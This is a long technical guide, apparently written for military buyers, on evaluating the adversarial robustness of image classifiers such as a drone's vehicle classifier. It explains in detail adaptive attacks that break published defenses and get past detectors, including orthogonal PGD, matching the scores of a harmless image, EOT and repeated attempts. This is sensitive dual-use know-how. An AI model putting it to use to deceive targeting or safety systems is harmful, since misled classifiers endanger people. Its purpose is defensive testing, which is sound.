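Many researchers begin with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two use APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and differ in their loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted label, and the fourth is the gradient-free Square attack. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

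AutoAttack is good at catching evaluations with too few steps or an unsuitable loss. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, one version of APGD left a distilled model with 99 percent accuracy, and the other reduced it to zero. AutoAttack is less reliable when a defense uses randomness or blocks the gradient. On a defense that transforms images at random, both versions of APGD left 12 percent accuracy, while EOT reduced it to zero. On a defense that compresses images, the better version left 51 percent, against 1 percent for an attack with BPDA. Pintor and colleagues didn't run FAB or Square in these comparisons, so the full AutoAttack set might have done better. It is still a fixed attack, and its creators describe it as a complement to adaptive attacks.

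RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on image classifiers and records a lower score if another attack achieves one. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models, describes it as the most widely used standardized benchmark of adversarial robustness. RobustBench also flags a score as potentially unreliable when Square beats the gradient attacks, which automates the check for one of the five warning signs.

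As of April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model labeled 93.7 percent of ordinary images correctly and 73.7 percent under attack. The runner-up was the same network with an added component called MeanSparse. It scored 75.3 percent under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but 73.1 percent under APGD with BPDA, slightly below the network without MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 categories, MeanSparse also appeared to help under AutoAttack and to hurt slightly under APGD with BPDA.

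An army buying a model can use the leaderboard to judge roughly what robust accuracy is plausible. If a vendor claims 90 percent at the leaderboard's perturbation limit but on harder images, the army should first suspect that the vendor's attack was too weak.

### Testing the attack software

The same attack can give very different results in different software libraries. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine models, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through a model per image. It recorded the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image, then scored each implementation by how close it came to these best results across all limits on the size of the change. No implementation scored 100 percent, which would mean matching the best result every time.

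On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, the original APGD code scored 90.9 percent and the version in ART, a popular library, scored 26 percent. ART's version started from five random points by default instead of one and used all the passes it was allowed, so allowing more passes might narrow the gap. On ImageNet, with a limit on the change to each pixel, the original code scored only 39 percent, while a version in another library that used a different loss scored 97 percent.

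*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) concludes that testers should audit attack code before relying on it, because a weak attack can invalidate a certificate of robustness. A test report is therefore incomplete if it lists only "APGD" without the library, version and settings. The paper's ranking of attack software helps testers choose a good starting point, but it averages over nine existing models and covers only gradient attacks on image classifiers.

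| Check | What a failure shows | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Five warning signs | The attack missed adversarial examples | That the gradient is reliable |
| Indicators of attack failure | The attack has a particular fault | That no stronger attack exists |
| Planted examples | The attack is too weak to support the score | That the tester aimed the attack at the right label |
| AutoAttack | The model is less robust than claimed | That the model would withstand an adaptive attack |
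| AttackBench score | The attack software does poorly on known models | That the attack suits the defense under test |

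## How is an attack built for one particular defense?

Testers who find that an attack missed adversarial examples still have to build a better attack. Tramèr and colleagues did this for thirteen defenses and recorded their process, including failed attempts, because earlier papers had usually shown only the final attack. They chose defenses that illustrated different ideas and attacked each with white-box access under the threat model its designers had set. The designers of twelve of the defenses replied and confirmed the results.

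### The working method

The tester first reads the paper that describes the defense and looks for signs that it might still be weak, such as a step that could block the gradient or a score that seems too good. The tester then reads the code, since the defense may work differently from its description, and tests each resulting hypothesis with a quick experiment. When one looks promising, the tester writes a loss function to match it, chooses a method for maximizing that loss, and runs the attack. If the attack fails, the tester finds out why and tries again.

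Suppose the drone classifier's filter blurs each image slightly and then rounds the pixels, and the model keeps 85 percent accuracy under PGD. The tester suspects that the rounding hides the gradient, so he removes the rounding and repeats the attack. If accuracy drops to 5 percent, the blur and the classifier offer little protection by themselves, and the tester looks for an attack that works with the rounding restored, probably using BPDA. If accuracy stays near 85 percent, rounding isn't the main reason PGD fails. The tester might then plot how the loss changes as the image moves away from the original. A jagged plot would suggest that the gradient is a poor guide for the attack, while a smooth one would suggest that the attack needs more steps or that the model really is robust.

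### Choosing what to attack

In every case, Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than the defenses' designers had tried. They began with ordinary gradient descent and added a component only when the simpler attack failed, because each addition is another chance to make a mistake and makes failures harder to explain.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the whole defense whenever possible. One of the thirteen defenses is a filter that compresses and rebuilds each image before classification. Its designers had computed adversarial examples on the classifier alone, then checked whether the filter neutralized them. They claimed over 75 percent accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change 55 pixels. But the filter had a usable gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack through the filter and the classifier together. The attack typically had to change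 about 15 pixels, the same as for an undefended model.

An attacker may need to target only one or two parts of a complicated defense. Another of the thirteen defenses used three networks and random numbers to compute a score with four terms for each label. Tramèr and colleagues compared the terms and found that only one varied much between labels. They attacked that term alone, averaging over extra random draws, and reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5 percent.

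The loss function also has to suit the defense. One defense places each image at a point in an abstract space and labels it by the nearest of ten fixed targets. An attack using the standard loss left accuracy at 24 percent because the model's scores were extreme. When Tramèr and colleagues instead moved the image's point toward each wrong target in turn, accuracy fell below 0.5 percent.

Even with a good loss, the attacker may need a different way to maximize it. Sometimes better settings are enough. Against one ensemble, taking more and larger steps cut accuracy from 48 to 10 percent. In other cases the attacker has to replace the gradient with a method that needs only the model's scores or labels.

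Tramèr and colleagues also recommend using a strong adaptive attack in adversarial training. Several of the thirteen defenses had the same problem as thermometer encoding. Their adversarial training used a weak attack, which made the defended model less robust than a model with adversarial training alone.

### Consistent loss functions

A loss function is consistent if a higher loss always means a stronger attack. An attacker can reach the highest possible value of an inconsistent loss function and still fail to fool the model.

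Suppose the drone classifier scores each label and outputs the one with the highest score. The attacker has a picture of a tank and, to keep the example small, can make only two changes to it, A and B. The scores for the other three labels stay low.

| Change | Tank score | Bus score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | Tank |
| A | 9 | 8 | Tank |
| B | 4 | 4.5 | Bus |

An attacker who wants the model to output "bus" might try to maximize the bus score. The best choice is then A, which raises that score to 8. But A also raises the tank score to 9, so the model still outputs "tank." A better search method wouldn't help, because A already gives the highest bus score.

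If the attacker instead maximizes the bus score minus the highest other score, A gives −1 and B gives 0.5. The attacker chooses B, and the model outputs "bus." This loss is above zero exactly when the attack succeeds.

The designers of one of the thirteen defenses made the same mistake as the attacker who maximizes only the bus score. Their defense uses a separate network to score each label, and their attack tried to raise the highest wrong score but not to lower the correct one. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the defense to hold up because its designers seemed to have done everything right. But when they targeted each wrong label in turn, using a loss that compared its score with the others, accuracy fell from 55 to 37 percent.

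An attack with an inconsistent loss can still succeed. Tramèr and colleagues knowingly used one against an ensemble that decides by majority vote, and reduced its accuracy to 1.5 percent. The inconsistency matters when an attack fails, because the loss function, rather than the model's robustness, may be the cause.

### k-Winners-Take-All

Some designers mask gradients on purpose. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, wanted to make adversarial examples hard to find, though not necessarily to eliminate them. Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers. Networks commonly set the negative numbers to zero, but k-Winners-Take-All sets all but the k largest to zero. In the strongest version, each layer kept a tenth of its numbers. A tiny change to the image can alter which numbers are kept, and the output then jumps.

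In a toy example, an attacker brightens one pixel by an amount t. A layer produces two numbers, 0.50 + t and 0.49 + 3t, and sets the smaller to 0. The next layer multiplies the first number by 4 and the second by −4 and adds the results. The model outputs "vehicle" when the sum is above 0.

With no change to the pixel, the first number is larger and the score is 2. The gradient is 4, so brightening the pixel appears to raise the score, and PGD therefore darkens it. If the limit is 0.1, PGD lowers the score only to 1.6 and the model still outputs "vehicle." But if the attacker brightens the pixel by just 0.01, the second number becomes larger and the score drops to −2.08.

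Xiao and colleagues tested k-Winners-Take-All on CIFAR-10 with several gradient attacks that could change each pixel by at most 0.031. With the defense, a normally trained network kept 13.1 percent accuracy and an adversarially trained one kept 50.7 percent. Without it, accuracy was 0 and 43.6 percent. They also argued that BPDA would fail because an attacker would have to approximate every layer and the errors would build up. Their black-box tests used only transfer attacks, which did worse than the gradient attacks, so they saw no sign of masking.

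Tramèr and colleagues doubted that the transfer attacks proved much. Two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally if their training starts from different random values, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. They therefore ran PGD on the defended model for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. Tramèr and colleagues then plotted the model's scores close to an original image. The scores stayed nearly flat, jumped, and flattened again, so the gradient described only a tiny region around each point.

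Based on the plot, an attacker might measure the slope over a wider region. In the toy example, they could compare the scores after brightening and darkening the pixel by 0.05. The score is −2.56 after brightening and 1.8 after darkening, so the attacker would correctly choose to brighten it. Tramèr and colleagues did something similar with whole images, averaging over 20,000 random changes at each of 100 steps. Accuracy fell from 13.1 percent to zero for the normally trained network and from about 50 to 0.16 percent for the adversarially trained one, so the defense had removed almost all the benefit of adversarial training.

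The attack evaluates the model about two million times per image, so in practice it requires a copy of the software.

### Error-correcting codes

In *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Verma and Swami of the US Army's research laboratory built a defense from a method that engineers use to send messages over noisy channels. The defense gives every label a codeword, a string of ones and zeros, and trains several networks to produce the digits. The model outputs the label whose codeword is closest to what the networks produce.

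Suppose the codeword for "tank" is 00000, for "bus" 11100 and for "truck" 00111. If an attacker makes the networks produce 10000 for a tank, "tank" is still the closest match. The attacker has to change at least two digits to get another label. In Verma and Swami's 32-digit version, any two codewords differ in 16 places, so the model can correct up to seven wrong digits. They expected an attacker to have trouble changing enough digits at once to change the label.

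This version scored 57.4 percent on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a limit of 0.031, compared with 47 percent for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model. Verma and Swami denied that masking explained the result, pointing out that accuracy fell toward zero as they raised the limit. They also noted that a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image of a handwritten digit gray, but their model still scored nearly 40 percent on the digits at that limit. Guessing among ten digits would score about 10 percent.

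Because of that score, Tramèr and colleagues looked for masking in the code. The model squashed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1, took logarithms, and converted the results to probabilities. The attack's loss function then took another logarithm. Rounding can erase small differences in such calculations. For example, squashing turns an output of 20 into 0.999999998, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The computed gradient is then zero, although the networks still respond to changes in the image.

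Tramèr and colleagues removed the squashing and the model's logarithm, then used a loss that compares scores directly, which reduced accuracy to below 20 percent. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels, started from five random points, and kept any image that fooled the model during the attack. These routine additions brought accuracy below 5 percent.

The idea may still have some value. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, blamed part of the failure on layers that the original networks shared, which made them easier to fool together. They built a version with 16 fully separate networks. Its accuracy was 41.1 percent under ordinary PGD, which returned only the image from its last step, and 26.4 percent when they kept images that had fooled the model at earlier steps. The ordinary models they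 compared it with fell almost to zero under at least one attack.

Philippon and Gagné also tried removing the squashing function, as Tramèr and colleagues had done. This slightly weakened PGD, leaving the model with 27.7 percent accuracy. But it strengthened another attack, which limits the overall size of the change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. Accuracy under that attack fell from 30.5 to 27.0 percent. Testers therefore have to try such a modification with each attack instead of assuming that it will help.

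### Telling a serious attack from a reused one

Tramèr and colleagues seem generous in saying that nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks. The study's case notes identify three papers with no explicit adaptive test, and Verma and Swami called their own attack procedures standard. Most of the other designers had tried, but the attacks they called adaptive were too weak to expose the problem.

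One defense blends each image with several random ones before classifying it. To attack it, its designers ran PGD repeatedly and averaged the resulting images. They reported about 57 percent accuracy under this attack, compared with 63 percent under one that ignored the defense. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the blending, which lowered accuracy to 43.9 percent, close to the 42.5 percent that the model scored without the defense.

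The designers' test would have satisfied a contract that required only "an adaptive attack." Naming a particular attack wouldn't be enough either, because someone can always build a weak defense that happens to stop it. An army has to examine how the testers built and ran their attack.

| Feature | Serious adaptive attack | Reused attack |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A specific reason why this defense might fail | A method that beat an earlier defense |
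| Target | The complete defended model | Often the bare classifier |
| Loss function | Testers explain why a higher loss brings the attack closer to success | The default, or several terms with no check on how they interact |
| Settings | Testers add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling | Published defaults |
| Failed attempts | Testers diagnose them and revise the attack | Testers take them as evidence of robustness |

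An adaptive attack should usually do better than one that ignores the defense. If it doesn't, the testers should explain why. There may be a good reason. For example, PGD already suits a model whose only protection is adversarial training.

A serious attack does not have to be new. One peer reviewer of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues asked how many of the thirteen defenses required a tailored attack, since PGD with better settings broke many of them. This gives buyers a reason to have testers tune the standard attacks properly before inventing new ones. Another reviewer objected that "white-box" described the attacker too vaguely. A test report should specify whether the attacker had the model's gradients, scores, labels or training data.

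Testers also need a reason to stop strengthening an attack. Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 37 percent accuracy on the defense with a separate network for each label because doubling the number of steps and restarting ten times lowered accuracy by only about one more point. The design was also simple, and they saw no reason to suspect gradient masking. They still described their confidence as a judgment based on experiments, since nobody had proved that a stronger attack was impossible.

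## How should detectors that reject suspicious inputs be tested?

Some vendors use a rejection defense instead of claiming that their model labels attacked images correctly. A detector flags suspicious inputs, and the system declines to act on them. A rejection defense sounds easier to build than a robust classifier, because noticing that someone has tampered with an image seems easier than labeling it correctly.

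Suppose the drone classifier's vendor replaces the filter with a detector. The detector computes a suspicion score g for each picture and rejects the picture if g is above a threshold, in which case the crew gets the picture without a label. An enemy who wants a tank labeled "bus" now has to make the classifier give that label and also keep g below the threshold. An attack that optimizes only for the label is a fixed attack, even if it runs for thousands of steps on the exact network the vendor will deliver.

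### The ten detectors of 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers. The first didn't know about the detector, the second knew how it was trained but not its parameters, and the third knew everything about it. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the first attacker. The third attacker got past all ten.

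One of the detectors was a separate neural network that caught 98 percent of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker did not try to evade it. Carlini and Wagner treated the classifier and detector as a single classifier with an extra label, "adversarial," assigned whenever the detector would reject the image. They then ran an ordinary targeted attack toward one of the real labels, so any successful image would both fool the classifier and get past the detector. The attack succeeded every time, with changes about 13 percent larger than those needed to fool an undefended model.

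Another detector relied on a statistical difference between altered and ordinary images of digits. The difference came from the border, where ordinary images almost always have zero brightness and standard attacks leave faint marks. An attacker can leave the border unchanged. The difference also disappeared on color photographs.

The hardest detector to beat switched off random neurons, ran the network many times and rejected any image on which the answers varied. The extra-label attack failed, and the detector still caught 60 percent of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent worked poorly because the detector's score and the classifier's scores were on very different scales. They instead attacked many fixed copies of the network at once, each with different neurons switched off, and succeeded 98 percent of the time. On CIFAR-10 this took changes about five times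 larger, though people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken. A tester who stopped after the first adaptive attack would have greatly overestimated how well the detector worked.

### When the two goals conflict

Attackers usually combine the two goals in one loss:

maximize L(x + δ, y) − λ · g(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

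The first term rewards a wrong label and the second penalizes suspicion. The weight λ sets how much the second matters compared with the first.

In a toy example with two pixels, brightening the first pixel by one unit raises L by 3 and g by 1, while brightening the second by one unit raises both by 1. The gradients are therefore (3, 1) for L and (1, 1) for g, so an attacker who follows the gradient of L also makes the image more suspicious. For simplicity, each step here follows the combined gradient itself, which is (3 − λ, 1 − λ).

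| λ | Step | Change in L | Change in g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | +6 | +2 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | +2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, −2) | −2 | −2 |

The detector will eventually reject the image if λ is 1, while at 3 the image looks less and less suspicious but the classifier keeps labeling it correctly. Only values from 2 up to just under 2.5 raise L without raising g. In a real network, the gradients of L and g change as the image changes, so a value of λ that works at the start of the attack may fail later.

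Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call the usual failure of attacks on detectors "perturbation waste". The attack uses up its permitted change pushing the detector score g further below the threshold than necessary, while the model still labels the input correctly.

Their first remedy drops λ. In a selective attack, each step pursues only one goal: it follows the classifier's gradient while the label is correct, and lowers g once the label is wrong. But if the gradients conflict, each step may undo the one before. Their second remedy, the orthogonal attack, removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal. While the label is still correct, the step is:

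∇L − (∇L · ∇g / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g

In the toy example, ∇L · ∇g is 4 and ‖∇g‖² is 2, so the step is (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). This step raises L by 2 and leaves g unchanged, as setting λ = 2 did, but the attacker didn't have to guess λ.

Bryniarski and colleagues tried both attacks on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model output the attacker's chosen label and the detector accepted the image. The attacks changed no pixel by more than 0.01, and the detector's threshold was set to reject 5 percent of ordinary images.

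| Detector | What it looks for | Success, per designers | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Signs that an attack has followed decoy weaknesses planted in training | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Unusual activity inside the network | At most 13% | 83% | 37% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Disagreement with a second, altered classifier | At most 9% | 91% | 93% |
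| Steganalysis | Unusual relations between neighboring pixels | 3% | Not run | 99% |

At the more common limit of 0.031, every attack Bryniarski and colleagues ran succeeded at least 99.6 percent of the time. The team rebuilt the steganalysis detector and replaced its final stage with a small neural network, so that result applies more to the idea than to the original software. Testers should try both attacks, because the more sophisticated one did less than half as well as the other against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller limit. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against using their method on a new detector without understanding why it works.

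### Copying a harmless image

An attacker can also avoid balancing two goals by imitating an image that the detector already accepts. Tramèr and colleagues did this to The Odds are Odd, a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how the classifier's scores change. Its designers expected noise to change the scores of altered images much more than those of ordinary ones, and claimed to detect 71.4 percent of attacks on CIFAR-10.

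Tramèr and colleagues split the detector's measurement into two parts, one that is large when noise often changes the label and one that is large when the model is unusually confident. PGD keeps pushing the model toward the wrong label, so the model's confidence in that label becomes suspiciously high. Attacks that minimize the change to the image stop just after the label flips, where a little noise flips it back. The designers had tested PGD with EOT, which makes the wrong label more stable under noise but doesn't reduce the excess confidence.

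The better attack picks an ordinary picture of, say, a bus and alters the tank until the classifier's scores for the two are nearly the same:

minimize ‖z(x′) − z(x_bus)‖²

Here z is the list of scores for all labels and x′ is the altered tank image. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17 percent of the images, or 10 percent in a version with ten kinds of noise. Averaging this loss over random noise reduced detection to zero, so the altered images were flagged less often than ordinary ones. Earlier research suggests that the scores of adversarially trained classifiers are much harder to match, so a tester would probably need another attack for one.

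### Tests of newer detectors

Recent papers vary widely in how they attack their own detectors. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals: the overall strength of the classifier's scores, how close the label is to flipping, and how much the output changes when the image is mirrored or cropped. Against fixed attacks, which Gursoy and Mansard state were not designed to evade the detector, TriScore had a better average result than 15 other detectors on all four networks tested. Even these attacks reduced several of the other detectors to little better than guessing on at least one network. The comparison doesn't show how TriScore would perform against an enemy who also tries to keep the detector's score low.

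*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) introduces a detector that checks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. A white-box attack on the classifier and detector together, using BPDA, left the detector on its own with 21 to 23 percent robust accuracy at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The result hardly changed across the three reported values of λ. A second test used a gradient-free attack that makes 1,000 queries and relies only on the classifier's output. This is a reasonable check for gradient masking in the classifier, but it doesn't measure how hard the detector is to evade, because the attack ignores the detector.

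An attack described as "joint" can still fail to target the detector. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a detector that runs two models on each image, one that finds objects and one that outlines them, and raises an alarm when their outputs disagree. The paper's joint attack maximizes the sum of the two models' losses. This makes both models wrong but doesn't push them toward the same wrong answer, and the detector easily detected the disagreement. A stronger test would add a term to the attack's objective that rewards agreement between the models.

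*GraphRectify* (2026) has a better test design. Each of its four attacks is meant to both fool the classifier and evade the detector, and it compares detectors on the same images with the same random starting points.

### What a detection claim implies

Buyers can also check a detection claim before running any attack. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size ε can build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2.

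Suppose the drone system is robust to changes of up to 8 brightness levels on a certain picture of a tank. That is, it labels the original "tank," and it either rejects each altered version within 8 levels or labels it "tank." An enemy now alters the picture by up to 4 levels. If the system accepts the altered picture, it labels it correctly. If the system rejects it, the army searches all pictures within 4 levels of the altered one until it finds one that the system accepts. At least one exists, because the original is within 4 levels. The picture the army finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original, so the system must label it "tank" too. The army now has a classifier that correctly labels every version of this picture altered by up to 4 levels, without rejecting any.

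The search would be far too slow to use in the field. But the slow classifier needs no new training data, and nobody knows how to make classifiers much more robust just by adding computing time. Tramèr therefore argues that robustness claimed for a detector at one limit deserves as much suspicion as the same robustness claimed for a classifier at half that limit.

"Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them" proves that a detector robust to perturbations of a given size can be converted into a classifier, too slow for practical use, that is similarly robust to perturbations half that size. The paper applies this result to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them imply classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector claimed 75 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best classifier scored 30 percent against perturbations half as large.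 None of the detector papers claimed a breakthrough in classification, and most had tested only fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector.

A buyer can do the same calculation by adding up the error rates a vendor reports. For another CIFAR-10 detector, the classifier mislabeled 5 percent of ordinary images, and the detector rejected up to 20 percent of ordinary images and missed up to 19 percent of attacks. These errors total at most 44 percent, so the claimed robust accuracy was at least 56 percent. The best classifier at half the limit achieved 10 percent. The designers had tested the detector with an adaptive attack, but it was probably too weak.

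The comparison needs current figures, such as the 73.7 percent scored by RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 classifier. A vendor who claims 90 percent on the same photographs, with rejections allowed and at twice the leaderboard's perturbation limit, implicitly claims to beat that classifier by 16 points.

The theorem doesn't prove such a claim false or rule out useful detectors. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε. Among defenses with mathematical proofs, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39 percent at 4/255, and a detector that runs at practical speed had 37 percent at 8/255. Detection may therefore double the change that a system can withstand, if rejecting an image is acceptable. The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial patches, because its proof adds two distances, and the usual measure of a patch, the size of a single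 block of changed pixels, doesn't add up that way.

### How to score a rejection

Suppose testers attack 1,000 images. The system rejects 500 and accepts 500, labeling 300 of the accepted images correctly and 200 incorrectly. It scores 80 percent if a rejection counts as a success and 30 percent if it counts as a failure.

Researchers use two conventions for scoring rejected attacks. *GAT* (2019) counts every rejected attack as properly handled, and so does Tramèr's theorem. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) gives credit only for images that the system accepts and labels correctly under every attack. A detector that rejected every altered image would score 100 percent under the first convention and zero under the second. A contract that requires "80 percent robust accuracy" without specifying the convention lets the vendor choose it.

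Whether a rejection should count as a success or a failure depends on what happens next. If a weapon sight that labels vehicles for a gunner rejects an image of an enemy tank, the tank's crew may benefit, because the gunner loses time identifying the tank by eye. If the enemy has altered a bus's appearance so that the sight labels it a tank, a rejection may prevent an attack on civilians. The army could therefore count rejected tanks as failures and rejected buses as successes. If 350 of the 500 rejected images showed tanks and 150 showed buses, the score would be (300 + 150) / 1,000, or 45 percent.

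Even the 30 percent may be too generous, because it comes from an attack that tried to avoid rejection. An enemy who wants a rejection only has to raise g above the threshold, so testers of a weapon sight should run a separate attack that does this.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) proposes that the penalty for rejecting an image be highest when the image is unaltered and fall as the alteration grows. This makes sense if a heavily altered input is no longer worth labeling. It suits a weapon sight less well, because a tank disguised with a lot of paint is as dangerous as an undisguised one.

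Some rejections also discard correct answers. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) points out that adversarially trained models label more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, and argues that a system should reject the images it would mislabel instead of every altered image. Testers can measure how many correct answers are lost by recording the label the classifier would have given each rejected image.

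A vendor can raise the detection rate of almost any detector by lowering its threshold, but this also causes more false alarms on ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner therefore want designers to report both rates, including at least the share of attacks caught when the detector rejects 1 percent of ordinary images. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a burden when attacks are rare. Suppose the drone photographs 10,000 vehicles, of which the enemy has altered 10, and the detector catches 9. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it also rejects about 500 ordinary vehicles, so the crew gets more than 50 false alarms for every altered vehicle detected. At a 1 percent rate, the crew still gets about 11.

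## Do randomness, ensembles and changing configurations stop an adaptive attacker?

An attacker with a copy of a defended model can test attacks on it before using them. Some vendors try to make those tests less reliable by making the model unpredictable. A drone classifier, for example, might rotate each picture by a random angle, add random noise to the network's weights, pick one of several models for each picture, or switch to a new model every week. An attacker can respond by designing an attack that works on average across these random choices, or by repeating an attack until one of them lets it succeed.

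### Expectation over transformation

Write θ for the random choice and f_θ for the model that results from it. The attacker doesn't know θ in advance, so he maximizes the average loss over all the choices:

maximize E_θ[ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Suppose the defense turns each picture 10 degrees left or right with equal probability. The average loss is half the loss for a left turn plus half the loss for a right turn. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the gradient of the average loss is the average of the two gradients. The same holds for any number of choices and, if the loss is smooth enough, for a continuous range of angles:

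∇E_θ[L] = E_θ[∇L]

With a continuous range, the attacker cannot compute every gradient. He draws n angles at random and averages their gradients instead:

∇E_θ[L] ≈ (1/n) · [ ∇L(f_θ₁(x), y) + … + ∇L(f_θₙ(x), y) ]

This average is the EOT gradient. The errors of independent draws partly cancel. If a single draw has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n draws has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

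Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel is 0.2 and single draws scatter around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. A single draw has the wrong sign 42 percent of the time, while an average of 25 draws is wrong 16 percent of the time and an average of 100 draws is wrong 2 percent of the time.

Each draw requires another pass through the model. An attack with 100 steps on 1,000 images takes 100,000 gradient computations without EOT and 2.5 million with 25 draws per step. Researchers typically use about 10 to 30 draws, according to *Stochastic Security* (2020).

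Testers can often avoid this extra computation. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated successful EOT attacks on five published defenses without averaging gradients over random draws. The original attack on random resizing and padding had used 1,000 steps with 30 draws each, or 30,000 gradient computations per image. Plain PGD succeeded on every image with 200 gradient computations. Across the five defenses, attacks without EOT succeeded 96 to 100 percent of the time, though some needed smaller steps and more of them. Because each step uses a new random draw, taking many small steps also averages over the randomness.

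EOT helped when the noise was heavy. Against a classifier that adds strong noise to each image, 1,000 plain steps reached the attacker's chosen label 34.8 percent of the time. With the same amount of computing, 100 EOT steps with 10 noise draws each reached it 40.3 percent of the time.

These results also cast some doubt on the earlier finding that parametric noise injection weakened the network. Popovic and colleagues attacked the plain network with ten-step PGD and the noisy one with ten steps of 25 draws each, which takes 25 times as much computing. A longer attack might have lowered the plain network's score too.

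### Why retraining removes the protection

Random changes to an image make the classifier less accurate as well as making attacks harder, so vendors usually retrain the classifier on randomly changed images. Gao and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that the protection shrinks as the classifier learns to ignore the changes.

Suppose a sensor reduces each vehicle to one number, which averages 1 for tanks and −1 for buses, with a standard deviation of 1. The model outputs "tank" when the number is above 0, and an enemy can shift the number by 0.5. The defense adds a random number with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Gao and colleagues' formulas then give these results:

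| Version | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Model adjusted to the random number | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Adjusted model, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

With the random number added, the model labels fewer vehicles correctly under attack than it did with no defense. The defense appears to help because Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the share of correct labels that survive the attack (last column). That share rises only because the model makes more mistakes before the attack. Adjusting the model and taking a vote recovers the lost accuracy and returns the system to its performance without the defense.

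The same thing happened with BaRT, a defense that applies several random transformations to each image. Gao and colleagues tested it with up to six transformations on ten categories of photographs. Retraining raised accuracy on ordinary images above 90 percent but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100 percent.

They concede that random transformations do hinder an attacker who knows little about them and can make few queries.

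### Repeated attempts

A random defense also gives the attacker a new chance with each submission of the same image. If the model labels an image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ. An attack that works 10 percent of the time has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 tries, because the probability that all 22 fail is 0.9²², or about 10 percent.

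*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker needs no gradient and doesn't have to improve the image between attempts. If the vendor fixes the random numbers once, the model's average accuracy at the first attempt stays the same, but submitting the same image again produces the same output.

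Robust accuracy from a single run can hide this weakness. Suppose the army attacks 1,000 pictures and the drone classifier labels 900 correctly. The same 100 pictures might fool it every time and the rest never, or every picture might fool it one time in ten. The classifier scores 90 percent in both cases, but after 22 attempts at each picture it still scores 90 percent in the first case and only about 10 percent in the second.

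Lucas and colleagues measured how repeated attempts affect randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Its accuracy fell as the attempts were repeated, even with the 100 copies its designers had used. The accuracy of a version that used the same noise every time stayed the same.

How much this matters depends on how the army uses the labels. If a single "bus" label makes the drone remove a tank from its target list, the attacker needs only one success. If the drone takes a majority vote over 11 video frames, an attack that works on 10 percent of frames wins the vote only about 3 times in 10,000, if the frames are independent. *Stochastic Security* argues for scoring the average prediction, with enough draws to estimate it accurately before declaring an attack successful. That method suits the drone that votes but would miss most of the danger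 to the drone that acts on a single label.

### How randomness hinders testers

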